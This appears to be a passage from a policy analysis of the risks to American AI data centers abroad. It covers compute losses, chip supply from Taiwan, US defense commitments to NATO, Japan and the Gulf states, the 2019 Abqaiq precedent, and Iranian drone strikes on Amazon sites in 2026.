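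A more plausible attack would hit one campus. AI compute draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. If the total were only 20 gigawatts, a one-gigawatt campus would be 5 percent of it, and losing it would set global AI compute back about 20 days.

The company that was using the campus would suffer more. Some forecasters expect OpenAI to have five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026 and its computing power to grow about fourfold a year. Losing one gigawatt out of six would set it back about seven weeks. Its American competitors would lose nothing directly and might gain customers, so a rival government trying to slow the United States as a whole would slow it much less than it slowed OpenAI.

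A delay in compute may also slow AI progress by less than the formula implies if the surviving chips can do the most important work. Researchers keep finding better methods, and they can go on training new models on the chips they have left.

### Moving chips from users to training

A developer that loses part of its compute can choose which work to give up. For example, a developer might have 100 units of compute, 80 at home and 20 abroad, and use 40 for training and research and 60 to serve users. If the foreign chips only serve users, destroying them would cut the capacity to serve users by a third, from 60 units to 40, without reducing the compute for training and research.

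Now suppose the foreign chips were doing half of the training. The developer could move 20 domestic units from serving users to training and end up in the same position, with 40 units for each. In this idealized case, the location of the training doesn't affect the result.

In practice, losing foreign data centers would make some difference to American frontier AI. Training needs fast connections between chips, so chips scattered over dozens of small inference sites can't easily replace a single campus. Switching would also take time. But companies do rent large blocks of compute from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A company that lost a campus abroad could look for a similar deal if it could afford one.

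The model itself would probably survive an attack. A finished model is a set of files, so a developer that keeps copies in several places would lose none of it if one data center were destroyed. The saved versions that protect a training run against sabotage would also limit the damage from an attack, provided that copies exist elsewhere. The developer would still lose the work done since the last save and, more importantly, the use of the chips.

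American companies could therefore make their ordinary customers bear most of the loss. This would frustrate a rival trying to slow frontier AI but might suit one whose aim is coercion.

### When the loss would be worse

Chips are scarce, so a company couldn't simply buy replacements. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that American hyperscalers already lack the compute to meet demand and face growing backlogs for Nvidia's newest chips. The price of renting a chip by the hour rose about 30 percent in early 2026. Manufacturers can't easily increase output either, because the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A company with enough money could outbid others for chips, but the other buyers would go without, and the country as a whole would have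 no more than before.

Moving chips away from users also reduces the revenue that pays for new chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helped it sign several large contracts for compute. A developer that turned customers away to protect its training would have less to spend a year later.

Slower growth in computing capacity can easily matter more than the physical destruction. If lost revenue and nervous lenders cut a year's additions of new chips by a tenth, capacity would grow 2.35-fold that year instead of 2.5-fold and end the year about 25 days behind. That is longer than the immediate delay from losing 5 percent of all existing compute, and unlike that delay, it would grow for as long as investors stayed away.

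In its April 2026 analysis of the Iran war, Epoch took this indirect damage more seriously than the strikes themselves, which had hit ordinary cloud sites rather than AI data centers. It expected the war to matter little for the AI industry unless the fighting escalated dramatically. Epoch rated buildings in the Gulf "medium" in importance to AI and Gulf capital "medium to high." That capital could pay for sites elsewhere if the region became unsuitable for data centers, but the closure of the Strait of Hormuz was cutting into the oil income it came from.

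Even so, the industry has many other sources of money. The Gulf's investments in AI reportedly total as much as $300 billion, but they arrive at tens of billions a year, while the industry's capital spending may soon exceed $1 trillion a year. If the Gulf supplied $50 billion of that trillion and withdrew it all, new construction would fall by about 5 percent, which would put the world about 12 days behind after a year. The loss could affect individual developers more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a leaked memo that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that the company would seek some of it despite his moral reservations.

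The war also showed that fighting can hurt data centers even if nobody attacks them. Gas prices rose by about 70 percent in Europe and Asia, while American prices stayed stable. Operators of existing sites could afford this because electricity for one H100 costs roughly $1,000 a year at American prices, and the chip rents for more than $15,000. But Epoch thought a 10 to 20 percent increase in total costs could be enough to stop some planned projects. American sites might eventually take the chips meant for those projects, if they could get grid connections.

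The United States would face a bigger danger if its most important training runs were abroad. The formula doesn't capture this because it counts every destroyed chip as the same loss, regardless of its location or use. A developer that had placed its flagship run on one Gulf campus, with no comparable cluster at home, could lose months finding or assembling another, even if the campus held only a few percent of the world's compute. In the attacker's calculation, that campus would be as valuable as an American site. The United States can partly prevent this through rules on which work may go abroad.

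### Why Taiwan matters more

An attack on data centers destroys existing chips, whereas an interruption of chip production would stop the growth that replaces them. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, makes and packages nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. If deliveries stopped, the world's AI computing capacity would stop growing (g = 1), and it would reach every later level behind schedule by at least the length of the interruption. By this measure, an eleven-week interruption would cause about as much delay as the loss of every AI data center outside the United States and China.

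Moving chips from one use to another would help much less in that case. A developer could protect its training by serving fewer users, but it needs several times as much compute every year and couldn't keep expanding that way for long. There is also no large alternative supplier. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. For these reasons, Epoch rated Asian chip factories "critically high" in importance in its analysis of the Iran war, although it thought the war was unlikely to stop them.

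Stopping chip production in Taiwan would hurt China too. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States, so a Chinese government that stopped production to improve its relative position in AI could easily make that position worse. Striking a data center in Japan would spare China that harm, but it would also slow American AI far less.

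## How does a host's agreement with the United States change the cost of attacking it?

Japan and the European members of NATO have treaties under which the United States has promised to act if someone attacks their territory. The UAE, where the largest foreign data center campus is under construction, has only a partner status and a letter of intent. Written promises probably make retaliation more likely, so a rival would risk more by striking a data center in Japan than one in Abu Dhabi. The effect is probably smaller than the word "guarantee" suggests, because even the strongest promises let Washington choose its response.

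### What the United States has promised

The widest promise is in NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty*, signed in 1949. Under Article 5, the members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on them all. Each must then assist the attacked member by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force." A member could arguably meet this obligation by sending anything from a shipment of generators to an armored division.

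Article 6 of the North Atlantic Treaty defines the area that Article 5 covers: the members' territory in Europe and North America, Turkey, islands in the North Atlantic above the Tropic of Cancer, and forces, ships and aircraft in or over those places. A data center in Frankfurt is covered no matter who owns it, but one in Bahrain is not, so Article 5 doesn't oblige the European allies to help the United States when Iran hits American servers there. Allies can still choose to help, as the United States did in 1982 when it gave Britain missiles, fuel and intelligence for the Falklands War, although the islands lie far south of the Tropic of Cancer.

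The 1960 treaty with Japan is narrower. Under Article V, each country recognizes that an armed attack on either of them "in the territories under the administration of Japan" would endanger its own safety, and declares that it would "act to meet the common danger" in line with its constitution. The article therefore covers an attack on American forces in Japan but not an attack on California. The reference to the constitution preserves the role of Congress, which has the power to declare war.

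The Senate approved the NATO treaty by 82 votes to 13, and it approved the Japanese treaty about two weeks after the hearing recorded in the Committee on Foreign Relations' *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security with Japan* (1960). Both treaties allow a party to leave on a year's notice. In practice a president may be able to give that notice alone, as Jimmy Carter did in ending the defense treaty with Taiwan. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but there is no such law for the treaty with Japan.

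None of the Gulf states has a treaty like these. Bahrain's 2023 agreement with Washington, which Britain joined in June 2025, comes closest in legal form. The full text is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement* (2026). Its trigger is broader than NATO's, since it includes the mere threat of external aggression, but its promise is much weaker. The parties will regard the aggression as "a matter of grave concern," meet immediately at the most senior levels, and carry out whatever economic, military or political response they decide on together, which could be very little. The White House called the agreement binding but not a treaty, according to *The United States and Bahrain Sign Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement* (2024). AGSIW's *Bahrain Sets the Pace for Enhanced Gulf Security Cooperation*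 adds that the administration only had to notify Congress.

Bahrain's agreement is for now harder to leave than NATO. A party can't withdraw until the agreement has been in force for five years, which will be late 2028 at the earliest, and must then give six months' notice. But the parties have little reason to withdraw, because the agreement commits them only to hold a meeting.

The American commitment to Qatar has the boldest wording. The White House's *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, an executive order, makes it American policy "to guarantee the security and territorial integrity" of the country. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2025, three weeks after Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha, the Qatari capital. The order promises "all lawful and appropriate measures," including military ones if necessary, in response to any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty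 or critical infrastructure. It also requires the Pentagon to keep joint plans with Qatar for a quick response, a requirement that neither treaty spells out.

The order is weaker than a treaty. The Senate had no part in it, Qatar promised nothing in return, and, as CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* points out, the next president can easily reverse it. The risk of reversal may be smaller than this suggests, since Qatar hosts the largest American base in the region and a president who wants to keep the base would hesitate to revoke the guarantee.

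The Saudi agreement of November 2025 is the hardest to assess because neither government has released the text. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) describes easier access for American defense firms, Saudi money to offset American costs, and stronger deterrence, but mentions no event that would oblige the United States to act. The Middle East Institute's *Trump MBS summit good feelings real commitments and unresolved questions* concluded that outsiders don't know whether the agreement contains language like Qatar's. Hartung (2025), a critic of the deal, read it as a giant step toward a commitment to defend the Saudi government by force. Trump also made Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally, which helps it buy and borrow American arms. Al Majalla's *No US-Saudi defence treaty yet, but a good first step* (2025) explains that the status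 carries no duty of defense and that a president can revoke it.

The UAE has the most limited written agreements with the United States, at least among those made public. The UAE Embassy's *UAE-US Security Relationship* lists President Biden's designation of the country as a Major Defense Partner and a 1994 agreement, updated in 2019, on training, stored American equipment and arms transfers. Breaking Defense's *US and UAE ink agreement formalizing major defense partnership* (2025) reports that the two governments followed this with a letter of intent in May 2025, agreeing to develop a "structured roadmap" for military cooperation.

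| Host | Instrument | Trigger | American promise | Senate consent | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members | Treaty, 1949 | Armed attack in the treaty area | Whatever assistance Washington deems necessary | Yes | One year's notice, restricted by a 2023 law |
| Japan | Treaty, 1960 | Armed attack on either country in territory Japan administers | To act against the common danger | Yes | One year's notice |
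| Qatar | Executive order, 2025 | Armed attack on territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure | Lawful and appropriate measures, military if necessary | No | Any president can revoke it |
| Bahrain | Executive agreement, 2023 | External aggression, or the threat of it | An immediate meeting and a joint decision | No | Six months' notice, after five years in force |
| Saudi Arabia | Defense agreement and ally status, 2025 | Unpublished | Unpublished; the status adds no duty of defense | No | Unpublished; a president can revoke the status |
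| UAE | Partner status, 2024; letter of intent, 2025 | None made public | Closer military cooperation | No | A president can drop it |

The largest foreign campuses are mostly going to countries near the bottom of the table. The five-gigawatt Emirati project is in the bottom row, and the much smaller Japanese sites are near the top.

### What the war changed

Bahrain, the United States and Britain met on March 5, during the 2026 war, as their agreement required. They held "extraordinary consultations" under Article II, according to nasser.bh (2026), the site of Bahrain's national security adviser. The adviser spoke with the head of US Central Command and the chief of the British armed forces.

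American promises to the Gulf have changed little since then. In June, Washington and Tehran reached a 14-point framework for ending the war. Pinfold and Ghuloom (2026) complained in *Gulf states deserve a deal that delivers regional calm* that it left out key Gulf security concerns. Secretary of State Marco Rubio toured the region that week and vowed that the United States would do nothing to undermine its allies there (Reuters, *Rubio says U.S. won't do anything that would undermine Gulf security*, 2026). His spoken assurance concerned how Washington would deal with Iran and did not oblige the United States to respond to an attack.

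In July, the United States moved the UAE into a more trusted category for export controls, a change the Emirati ambassador welcomed in *UAE Welcomes US Decision to Advance Export Control Designation* (Al Otaiba, 2026). The new status should make it easier to ship advanced American technology to the Emirates, but it adds nothing to the promise to protect that technology once it's there. The gap between what American companies keep in the country and what Washington has pledged to defend is likely to grow.

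The Gulf states have meanwhile looked for protection elsewhere. On August 7, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan agreed in Mecca to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The Arab Center Washington DC's *Diversification Without Substitution* (2026) casts doubt on whether the pact would produce a real military response, since it sets up no joint command or standing forces and its text is secret. The Polish research institute PISM's *The Saudi-Turkish-Pakistani Mecca Agreement* (2026) notes that reports of American plans to scale back in the Middle East appeared shortly after the signing. Pakistan has since made a defense agreement with Kuwait too. Freer's *In America First era, Persian Gulf states beef up security* (2026) describes these agreements as part of a hedging strategy that began years before the war and doesn't amount to abandoning the United States. Mason and Jalkebro's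 *The End of Managed Escalation in the Gulf* (2026) finds no other power that could take America's place.

### Would an attack on a data center count as an armed attack?

Both treaties and the Qatari order depend on the phrase "armed attack," and none of the three defines it. A missile strike that destroyed a server hall would probably qualify even if the hall were privately owned, because it stands on the host's soil and an attack on the building is an attack on that soil. A merchant ship, by contrast, is legally tied to a state by its flag. NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which the attackers used civilian airliners and destroyed, among other things, an office complex in New York. It would be hard to argue that the treaty covers Germany but not a company's servers there.

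A government that wanted to avoid its treaty obligation would have a better excuse if the attack was small. The International Court of Justice held in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, judged by their scale and effects. The attacks of September 11, 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people, whereas one drone that wrecks some cooling equipment at night and hurts nobody might not qualify. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force, however small, can justify self-defense, so it and its allies could disagree about whether the same strike had triggered the treaty.

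It is harder still to tell whether a cyberattack would trigger a defense treaty. NATO's leaders declared in 2014 that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, and that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that a series of smaller cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. The United States and Japan stated in 2019 that a cyberattack could, in certain circumstances, fall under Article V of their security treaty. Most lawyers would judge a cyberattack by the damage it does. Malicious code that sets a building on fire has effects much like a bomb's, but erasing customers' data or keeping a cloud service offline for a week does not, unless people die because a hospital lost its systems. In 2022, after Iranian hackers disabled government services in Albania, a NATO member, the Albanian government considered asking NATO to invoke Article 5 but instead broke off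 relations with Iran.

Sabotage by hired agents raises the same doubt about scale, and the allies also have to establish who was behind it. Even after the September 11 attacks, the deadliest terrorist attack in history, NATO invoked Article 5 only provisionally at first. It did so within a day, but confirmed the decision on October 2, 2001, once the United States had presented evidence that the attack came from abroad. Investigators could take months to find out who caused a transformer fire, and by then few governments would be eager to retaliate.

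Bahrain's looser term, "external aggression," might cover sabotage more easily, but it leads only to a meeting, so the parties lose little by defining it broadly. Qatar's order is the only one of these texts to name critical infrastructure, and it leaves that term undefined as well. A data center in Doha would be on Qatari territory anyway, so the phrase probably matters more for offshore gas platforms, undersea cables and the like. It might also help an American official who wanted to treat the crippling of a Qatari data center as serious, but it would not make a cyberattack an armed attack.

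Under international law, the case for an American military response also depends partly on the host. The loss of a company's building abroad is not clearly an armed attack on the United States itself, so the United States would normally justify force as collective self-defense on the host's behalf. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice required the victim state to declare that it had been attacked and to ask for help. A host that feared further strikes could call the attack an accident, which would leave the United States with a much weaker legal case for responding, even if its treaty with the host is strong.

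### Do defense pacts deter?

Political scientists have tried to measure whether such promises deter attacks. *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), by Brett Ashley Leeds, examined pairs of states in each year from 1816 to 1944 to see whether one started a militarized dispute with the other, meaning that it threatened, displayed or used force. Earlier researchers had mostly treated all alliances alike, but Leeds sorted them by what the texts promised. States were less likely to start a dispute with a country whose allies had promised to defend it, and more likely to start one if they had an ally who had promised to join an attack or stay neutral. *Defense Pacts: A Prescription for Peace?* (2011), by Johnson and Leeds, extended the data to 2001 and again found that states with defense pacts were attacked less often.

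Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers challenged the claim that defensive alliances deter attacks in *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015). They compared states before and after they gained a defensive ally and found no general drop in disputes. Leeds and Johnson replied that this design was poorly suited to the question. The disagreement is partly about who signs pacts. A government that expects trouble looks for allies, so its new pact may be followed by a war that was coming anyway, which makes pacts look ineffective. If a patron prefers to protect countries that nobody is likely to attack, pacts will seem to deter more than they do.

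Estimates of how often allies keep their promises once a war starts vary widely. A 1980 study by Alan Sabrosky put the figure at 27 percent. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) found a rate of about 75 percent for 1816 to 1944. It checked what each treaty required, so an ally that had promised help only against one particular enemy did not count as unfaithful for staying out of a war against another. *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the count to 2003 and found a rate of 50 percent overall, with 66 percent before 1945 and 22 percent afterward. The rate for defense pacts alone was 41 percent.

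The 22 percent figure covers only the promises that someone chose to test, so it is probably too pessimistic a guide to pacts that no one has dared to test for decades, such as those with Japan and Europe. Suppose that in 80 of 100 pacts the ally is firm and would fight 90 percent of the time, and in the other 20 it is weak and would fight 10 percent of the time. If all 100 were tested, allies would keep 74 percent of their promises on average. Now suppose that attackers can usually tell the two kinds apart, and that of ten wars, eight are against countries with weak allies and two against countries with firm ones. Allies would then fight in an average of 2.6 of the ten wars, and a researcher would record a reliability of 26 percent. Deterrence lowers the recorded rate because it keeps most of the firm pacts from being tested. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much of the fall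 in reliability after 1945 has this cause.

Even on the pessimistic figures, the chance of retaliation would deter some attacks. In the earlier illustrative numbers, the attacker loses 30 if there is serious retaliation, so a 22 percent chance of it means an expected loss of 6.6. That is enough to deter an attack on a site worth 2 to the attacker, but not on one worth 10. At 41 percent the expected loss is 12.3, which is enough to protect both sites. A pact therefore matters most for the important campuses, which is a reason not to build them in countries without one. The comparison is rough because the percentages are based on how often allies joined wars, whereas a president might answer a single raid with a limited strike, which is more likely and less damaging to the attacker.

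The United States might retaliate for an attack on a host country even without a defense pact. It had no treaty obligation to defend Kuwait in 1990, yet it sent half a million troops to the region. A rival considering an attack on the UAE has to account for that possibility.

### Iran and the six Gulf monarchies

In the 2026 war, Iran struck all six Gulf monarchies. All of them host American forces or give them access to bases, but their agreements with the United States ranged from Qatar's written guarantee to the older cooperation and access arrangements of Kuwait and Oman. Asia Times (2026) counted at least 390 ballistic missiles and 830 drones in the first two days, aimed at military sites but also at airports, ports and hotels. Qatar's case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that written guarantees deter attacks. In June 2025, before Qatar had its guarantee, Iran warned the Qataris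 and then fired 14 missiles at a single base there. Nine months later, with the guarantee in force, Iran attacked Ras Laffan, the center of Qatar's gas industry.

So the order did not protect Qatar in this war. It's hard to conclude more, because every country in the comparison had the same outcome. Comparing the number of missiles per country wouldn't isolate the order's effect, because the totals would also reflect how near each country is to Iran, how many American bases it has and how good a target its economy makes.

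The bigger problem with the test is that the United States was already bombing Iran. Mason and Jalkebro put the number of American and Israeli strikes at more than 15,000 by mid-March. Iran therefore already faced most of the retaliation that the American guarantee to Qatar could threaten. It also had no conventional weapon that could reach the American mainland, so the hosts were its nearest American-linked targets. In that situation, an agreement can even make a host more likely to be attacked, because it often brings bases that an enemy wants to hit.

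We can infer little from this about Japan or Germany, because none of the six monarchies had a Senate-approved treaty with the United States. The war also didn't test what a treaty should do best, which is to deter a rival from attacking first when it is at peace with the United States and wants to remain so.

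## What did the American response to the 2019 attack on Saudi oil plants show?

Drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil plants in September 2019, when the United States and Iran were not at war. Washington blamed Iran and responded with sanctions, troop deployments and, reportedly, a cyber operation, but not with airstrikes. The case gives rivals reason to hope that striking a partner's infrastructure will bring a mild response, though the absence of American deaths probably mattered more than the plants' location outside the United States.

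### The attack and the repair

By the Saudi count, at least 18 drones and seven cruise missiles struck the Abqaiq oil processing plant and the Khurais oil field, both owned by the state oil company, Saudi Aramco, early on September 14. Abqaiq is the world's largest plant for making crude oil safe to ship. The attack stopped production of 5.7 million barrels a day, more than half of Saudi output and about 5 percent of world supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Saudi Oil Facilities*. No deaths were reported. Saudi air defenses apparently shot down none of the weapons.

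On the first day of trading after the attack, the price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose from $60.22 to $69.02 a barrel. As a rule of thumb, each lasting $1 increase in the price of a barrel adds about 2.4 cents to a gallon of fuel, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Saudi Arabia crude oil production outage affects global crude oil and gasoline* (2019). If the increase had lasted, American drivers would have paid about 21 cents more per gallon, even though the United States by then bought little Saudi oil. But prices fell the next day, when Aramco reported that Abqaiq was already producing 2 million barrels a day. By September 27, Brent was less than $2 above its price before the attack.

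Saudi Aramco says it restored production within 11 days after the attack, while the EIA estimated that this took 19 days, until October 3 (S&P Global Platts, 2019). Aramco didn't expect to regain its full capacity, meaning the most it could pump, until the end of November, according to Fortune (2019). Customers noticed little of this because Aramco had large stocks and could pump more from other fields. Saudi output averaged 8.5 million barrels a day in September, down from 9.85 million in August. The drop amounted to about 40 million barrels over the month, less than a quarter of what the kingdom had held in storage that summer.

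### Who was responsible

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen and was at war with a Saudi-led coalition, said they had carried out the attack with ten drones. UN officials who examined the debris found too many points of impact for ten drones, and more than one type of weapon. They told the Security Council in December that the Houthis weren't known to have the kind of drones used, but that the UN couldn't yet confirm that the weapons were of Iranian origin, according to the UN text of the briefing.

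A separate UN panel concluded in January 2020 that the weapons could not have reached the plants from Houthi territory. The plants were at least 1,000 kilometers away, and the panel put the maximum range of the drones at 900 kilometers and that of the missiles at 800. The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report* notes that the panel did not blame Iran. According to the Washington Institute, the panel left open the possibility that the weapons had been launched from inside Saudi Arabia, a ship or an aircraft.

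The UN went further in June 2020, when its political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the Security Council that the weapons or their parts were of Iranian origin (*Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action remains best way*). Some components had gone to Iran in 2016 and 2018, and the missiles matched others that the US Navy had seized at sea. This evidence concerns who made the weapons and doesn't settle who fired them. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, replied that the United States had coerced the UN into relying on forged documents (Crisis Group).

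Governments reached their conclusions much sooner. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Iran on the day of the attack. Four days later, Saudi officials displayed debris and said that Iran had sponsored the attack, but didn't say where it was launched from. Japan's defense minister said he knew of no information that pointed to Iran and believed the Houthis' claim of responsibility. On September 23 the leaders of France, Germany and Britain declared that there was "no other plausible explanation" than Iranian responsibility. Their statement, which the UK government published as *Joint statement by the heads of state and government* (2019), also called for de-escalation, so agreeing with Washington about the culprit did not mean supporting a military response.

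### What Washington did

President Trump wrote on September 15 that the United States was "locked and loaded" but was waiting for the Saudis to say whom they blamed and on what terms to proceed. He soon added that he had not promised to protect them.

On September 20 the United States sanctioned Iran's central bank and sovereign wealth fund. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Iran’s Central Bank and National Development Fund* quotes Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin calling the attack on Saudi Arabia brazen and unacceptable. Mnuchin also described the two institutions as Iran's last remaining source of funds (Crisis Group). If he was right, the United States was running out of things to sanction, and threatening more sanctions could do little to deter the next attack.

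The military response was defensive. The Pentagon first announced one battery of Patriot air defense missiles, four radars and 200 personnel (Dahlgren 2019, *US Deploying Air and Missile Defenses to Saudi Arabia*). In October it added two fighter squadrons, two more Patriot batteries and a THAAD system, which intercepts ballistic missiles. Although the US government said Iran had just attacked Saudi Arabia, Defense Secretary Mark Esper described the deployment as a message to Iran not to strike another sovereign state, "or we will respond" (Crisis Group). Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon had sent about 14,000 additional troops to the region since May. Most of that increase came before the attack and did not prevent it.

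Two American officials also told Reuters about a secret cyber operation in late September against Iran's ability to spread propaganda. One said it affected physical hardware. According to the report, carried by SABC News, the operation appeared more limited than others against Iran that year.

In the attacker's calculation, the American response looks most like the case in which retaliation is likely but mild. If Iran was responsible, it still faced some consequences. The new air defenses made another attack harder, and the new troops made it more likely that another attack would kill Americans.

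### Why Washington held back

Uncertainty about the attacker is probably the weakest explanation. A White House spokesman said on September 17 that the administration couldn't definitively blame Iran, but three days later it was confident enough to impose sanctions. Bombing would have required stronger evidence, especially to win over allies, but the allies had accepted Iran's responsibility by September 23.

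The lack of a defense treaty made it easier for Trump to say that he had promised nothing. American presidents had treated Gulf oil as a vital interest since 1980, when Jimmy Carter pledged to use force if an outside power tried to control the region. But that pledge was aimed mainly at the Soviet Union. A treaty might not have changed the outcome, because Washington had been just as restrained that June over the loss of its own property. Four incidents within eight months allow a rough comparison.

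| Date | Incident | American deaths | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Iran shoots down an American surveillance drone | None | Cyber operation and sanctions; Trump calls off an airstrike |
| September 2019 | Drones and missiles hit the Saudi oil plants | None | Sanctions, troops, air defenses, reported cyber operation |
| December 2019 | An Iranian-backed militia fires rockets at a base in Iraq | One | Airstrikes on the militia, then the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani |
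| January 2020 | Iran fires missiles at bases in Iraq that house American troops | None | More sanctions |

Iran announced that it had shot down the drone in June, so nobody doubted who was responsible. *U.S. Military Carried Out Secret Cyber Strike on Iran* (Nakishima and Sonne, 2019) reported that the cyber operation disabled a database Iran used to target tankers. Trump said he had called off the airstrike because it might have killed 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

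Trump used lethal force after the one incident in which an American died. Other circumstances also differed, because a crowd had attacked the American embassy in Baghdad and officials said Soleimani was planning further attacks. But Trump's aversion to war can't by itself explain why he responded differently. He said on September 20 that restraint "shows far more strength" and that he wanted to avoid all-out war (RFE/RL), and less than four months later he ordered the killing of Soleimani, one of the most powerful men in Iran.

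Saudi reluctance and the quick repair of the plants made restraint easier. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told *60 Minutes* that he much preferred a political solution to a military one, and that a war with Iran would wreck the world economy. Iran had threatened all-out war if anyone retaliated, and the Saudi oil plants would have been obvious targets. The falling oil price also removed much of the pressure on Trump. He might have chosen differently if the plants had stayed shut for months, but none of the other three incidents helps to settle whether he would have.

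### What the Gulf states and Iran concluded

Saudi Arabia began to settle with the Houthis, who had claimed the attack. On September 20 the Houthis offered to stop firing missiles at the kingdom if the airport in Yemen's capital reopened and ships could freely reach the port of Hodeidah. In October and November, coalition airstrikes fell sharply and the Houthis launched no missiles or drones at Saudi Arabia, according to the United Nations (2020) panel. Each side released prisoners, and the Saudi deputy defense minister traveled to Oman, apparently to talk with the Houthis.

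Riyadh also approached Tehran. Iraq's prime minister, Adil Abdul-Mahdi, said that Soleimani had been bringing him Iran's reply to a Saudi message when the Americans killed him. Direct talks began in Baghdad in 2021, and China brokered the restoration of diplomatic relations in 2023. The weak American response may have encouraged this outreach, but it was not the only cause. The UAE had sent coast guard officials to Tehran in July 2019, several weeks before the attack.

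Mason and Jalkebro describe the Gulf states as still relying on American protection while hedging against its limits through missile defenses and selected partnerships. Prince Turki al-Faisal, a former Saudi intelligence chief, complained in 2021 that Washington was withdrawing Patriot batteries while missiles and drones were hitting the kingdom. His complaint suggests that the Saudi government still wanted American protection.

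Iran's conclusions are harder to establish, since it denied any part in the attack. An unnamed American official told CBS News that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had approved it on condition that Iran could deny involvement. If that is true, he took the risk of retaliation seriously but thought secrecy would reduce it enough. No attack of similar size on Saudi oil followed until the war of 2026. The American deployments may have helped deter one, but the Saudi talks with Iran and the Houthis also gave both less reason to try. An attacker who cared more about changing Saudi policy than American policy could count the September 2019 attack as a partial success.

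### An AI campus instead of an oil plant

A one-gigawatt campus might hold about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, which is similar to the share of world oil supply that Saudi Arabia lost. But the American government might react differently to losing such a campus.

American ownership would make a strong response more likely. Abqaiq belonged to the Saudi state, whereas Amazon's sites in the Gulf belong to an American company with influence in Washington. Some campuses are less clearly American. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to run. American ownership also does not guarantee a strong response, since there was none when Iran shot down a US Navy drone in June 2019. But a large AI campus costs hundreds of times as much as that drone, and a president would find its loss harder to dismiss.

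An American data center may have about as many Americans on site as a Saudi oil plant. Aramco employs Americans too, and about 200 people were at Khurais during the attack, which reportedly killed none of them. An attack on a data center might also kill no Americans, and the incidents of 2019 and 2020 suggest that the United States would then be less likely to respond forcefully. American deaths would be more likely if many American engineers were on site, for instance to install new chips.

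Slow repair of a data center could make retaliation more likely. Aramco could supply its customers from storage tanks, but nobody can store computing power for later use, and a developer might wait months for new chips. The loss would stay in the news, and companies would keep pressing for action. A long outage would also increase the attacker's gain, so the higher risk of retaliation might not deter the attack.

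Voters notice the price of gasoline far more than the price of renting a chip, so the loss of a campus would create less public pressure to respond than an attack on oil plants. But oil prices can also be a reason for restraint, because a wider Gulf war would raise them much further. That reason would still apply if the campus were in Abu Dhabi, since retaliation could expose the region's oil plants to attack, but much less if it were in Frankfurt.

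Abqaiq had no special role in American military operations. If American forces depended on a data center, a strong response to an attack on it would be more likely, especially during a military campaign, because commanders would want to restore service quickly and prevent another attack. But the attacker could describe the data center as a military target, as Iranian state media did after the 2026 strike in Bahrain. Washington might have trouble responding to that claim publicly without revealing what the servers were doing, and allies that doubted its account would be less willing to support retaliation.

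## What happened when Iran attacked American data centers in the Gulf in 2026?

Iranian drones badly damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, and by September Amazon had concluded that it could not recover some of the data stored there. The attacks showed that an enemy can reach such sites and put them out of service for many months. But the attacks are weak evidence that a rival would choose to hit data centers abroad rather than in the United States, because Iran was already under heavy bombardment and had no comparable way to strike American territory.

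### The first strikes

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and Iran responded the same day by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring countries. Before sunrise on March 1, Shahed drones, which fly into their targets and explode, hit two data centers in the UAE that belonged to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* leaves open whether that drone narrowly missed the data center or was aimed at something else.

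Amazon took about two days to confirm the cause. It first reported power and connectivity problems. It then said, according to The Stack, that unspecified "objects" had struck a building and started a fire. On March 3 it acknowledged the drone strikes, which had damaged the buildings and cut their power. According to its notices, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), putting out the fires also caused water damage.

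The attacks disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Three large Emirati banks reported significant outages, and Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery platform, went down. CSIS judged in March that the disruption was extensive and the damage moderate, but the damage turned out to be worse than that.

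### More strikes and more threats

On March 11 a missile hit a data center in Tehran owned by Bank Sepah, a state bank. The data center held salary data for the Iranian army and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and the strike interrupted pay to parts of the military. American or Israeli forces apparently fired the missile, according to NDTV's *Oracle Office In Dubai Hit In Iran Strikes*.

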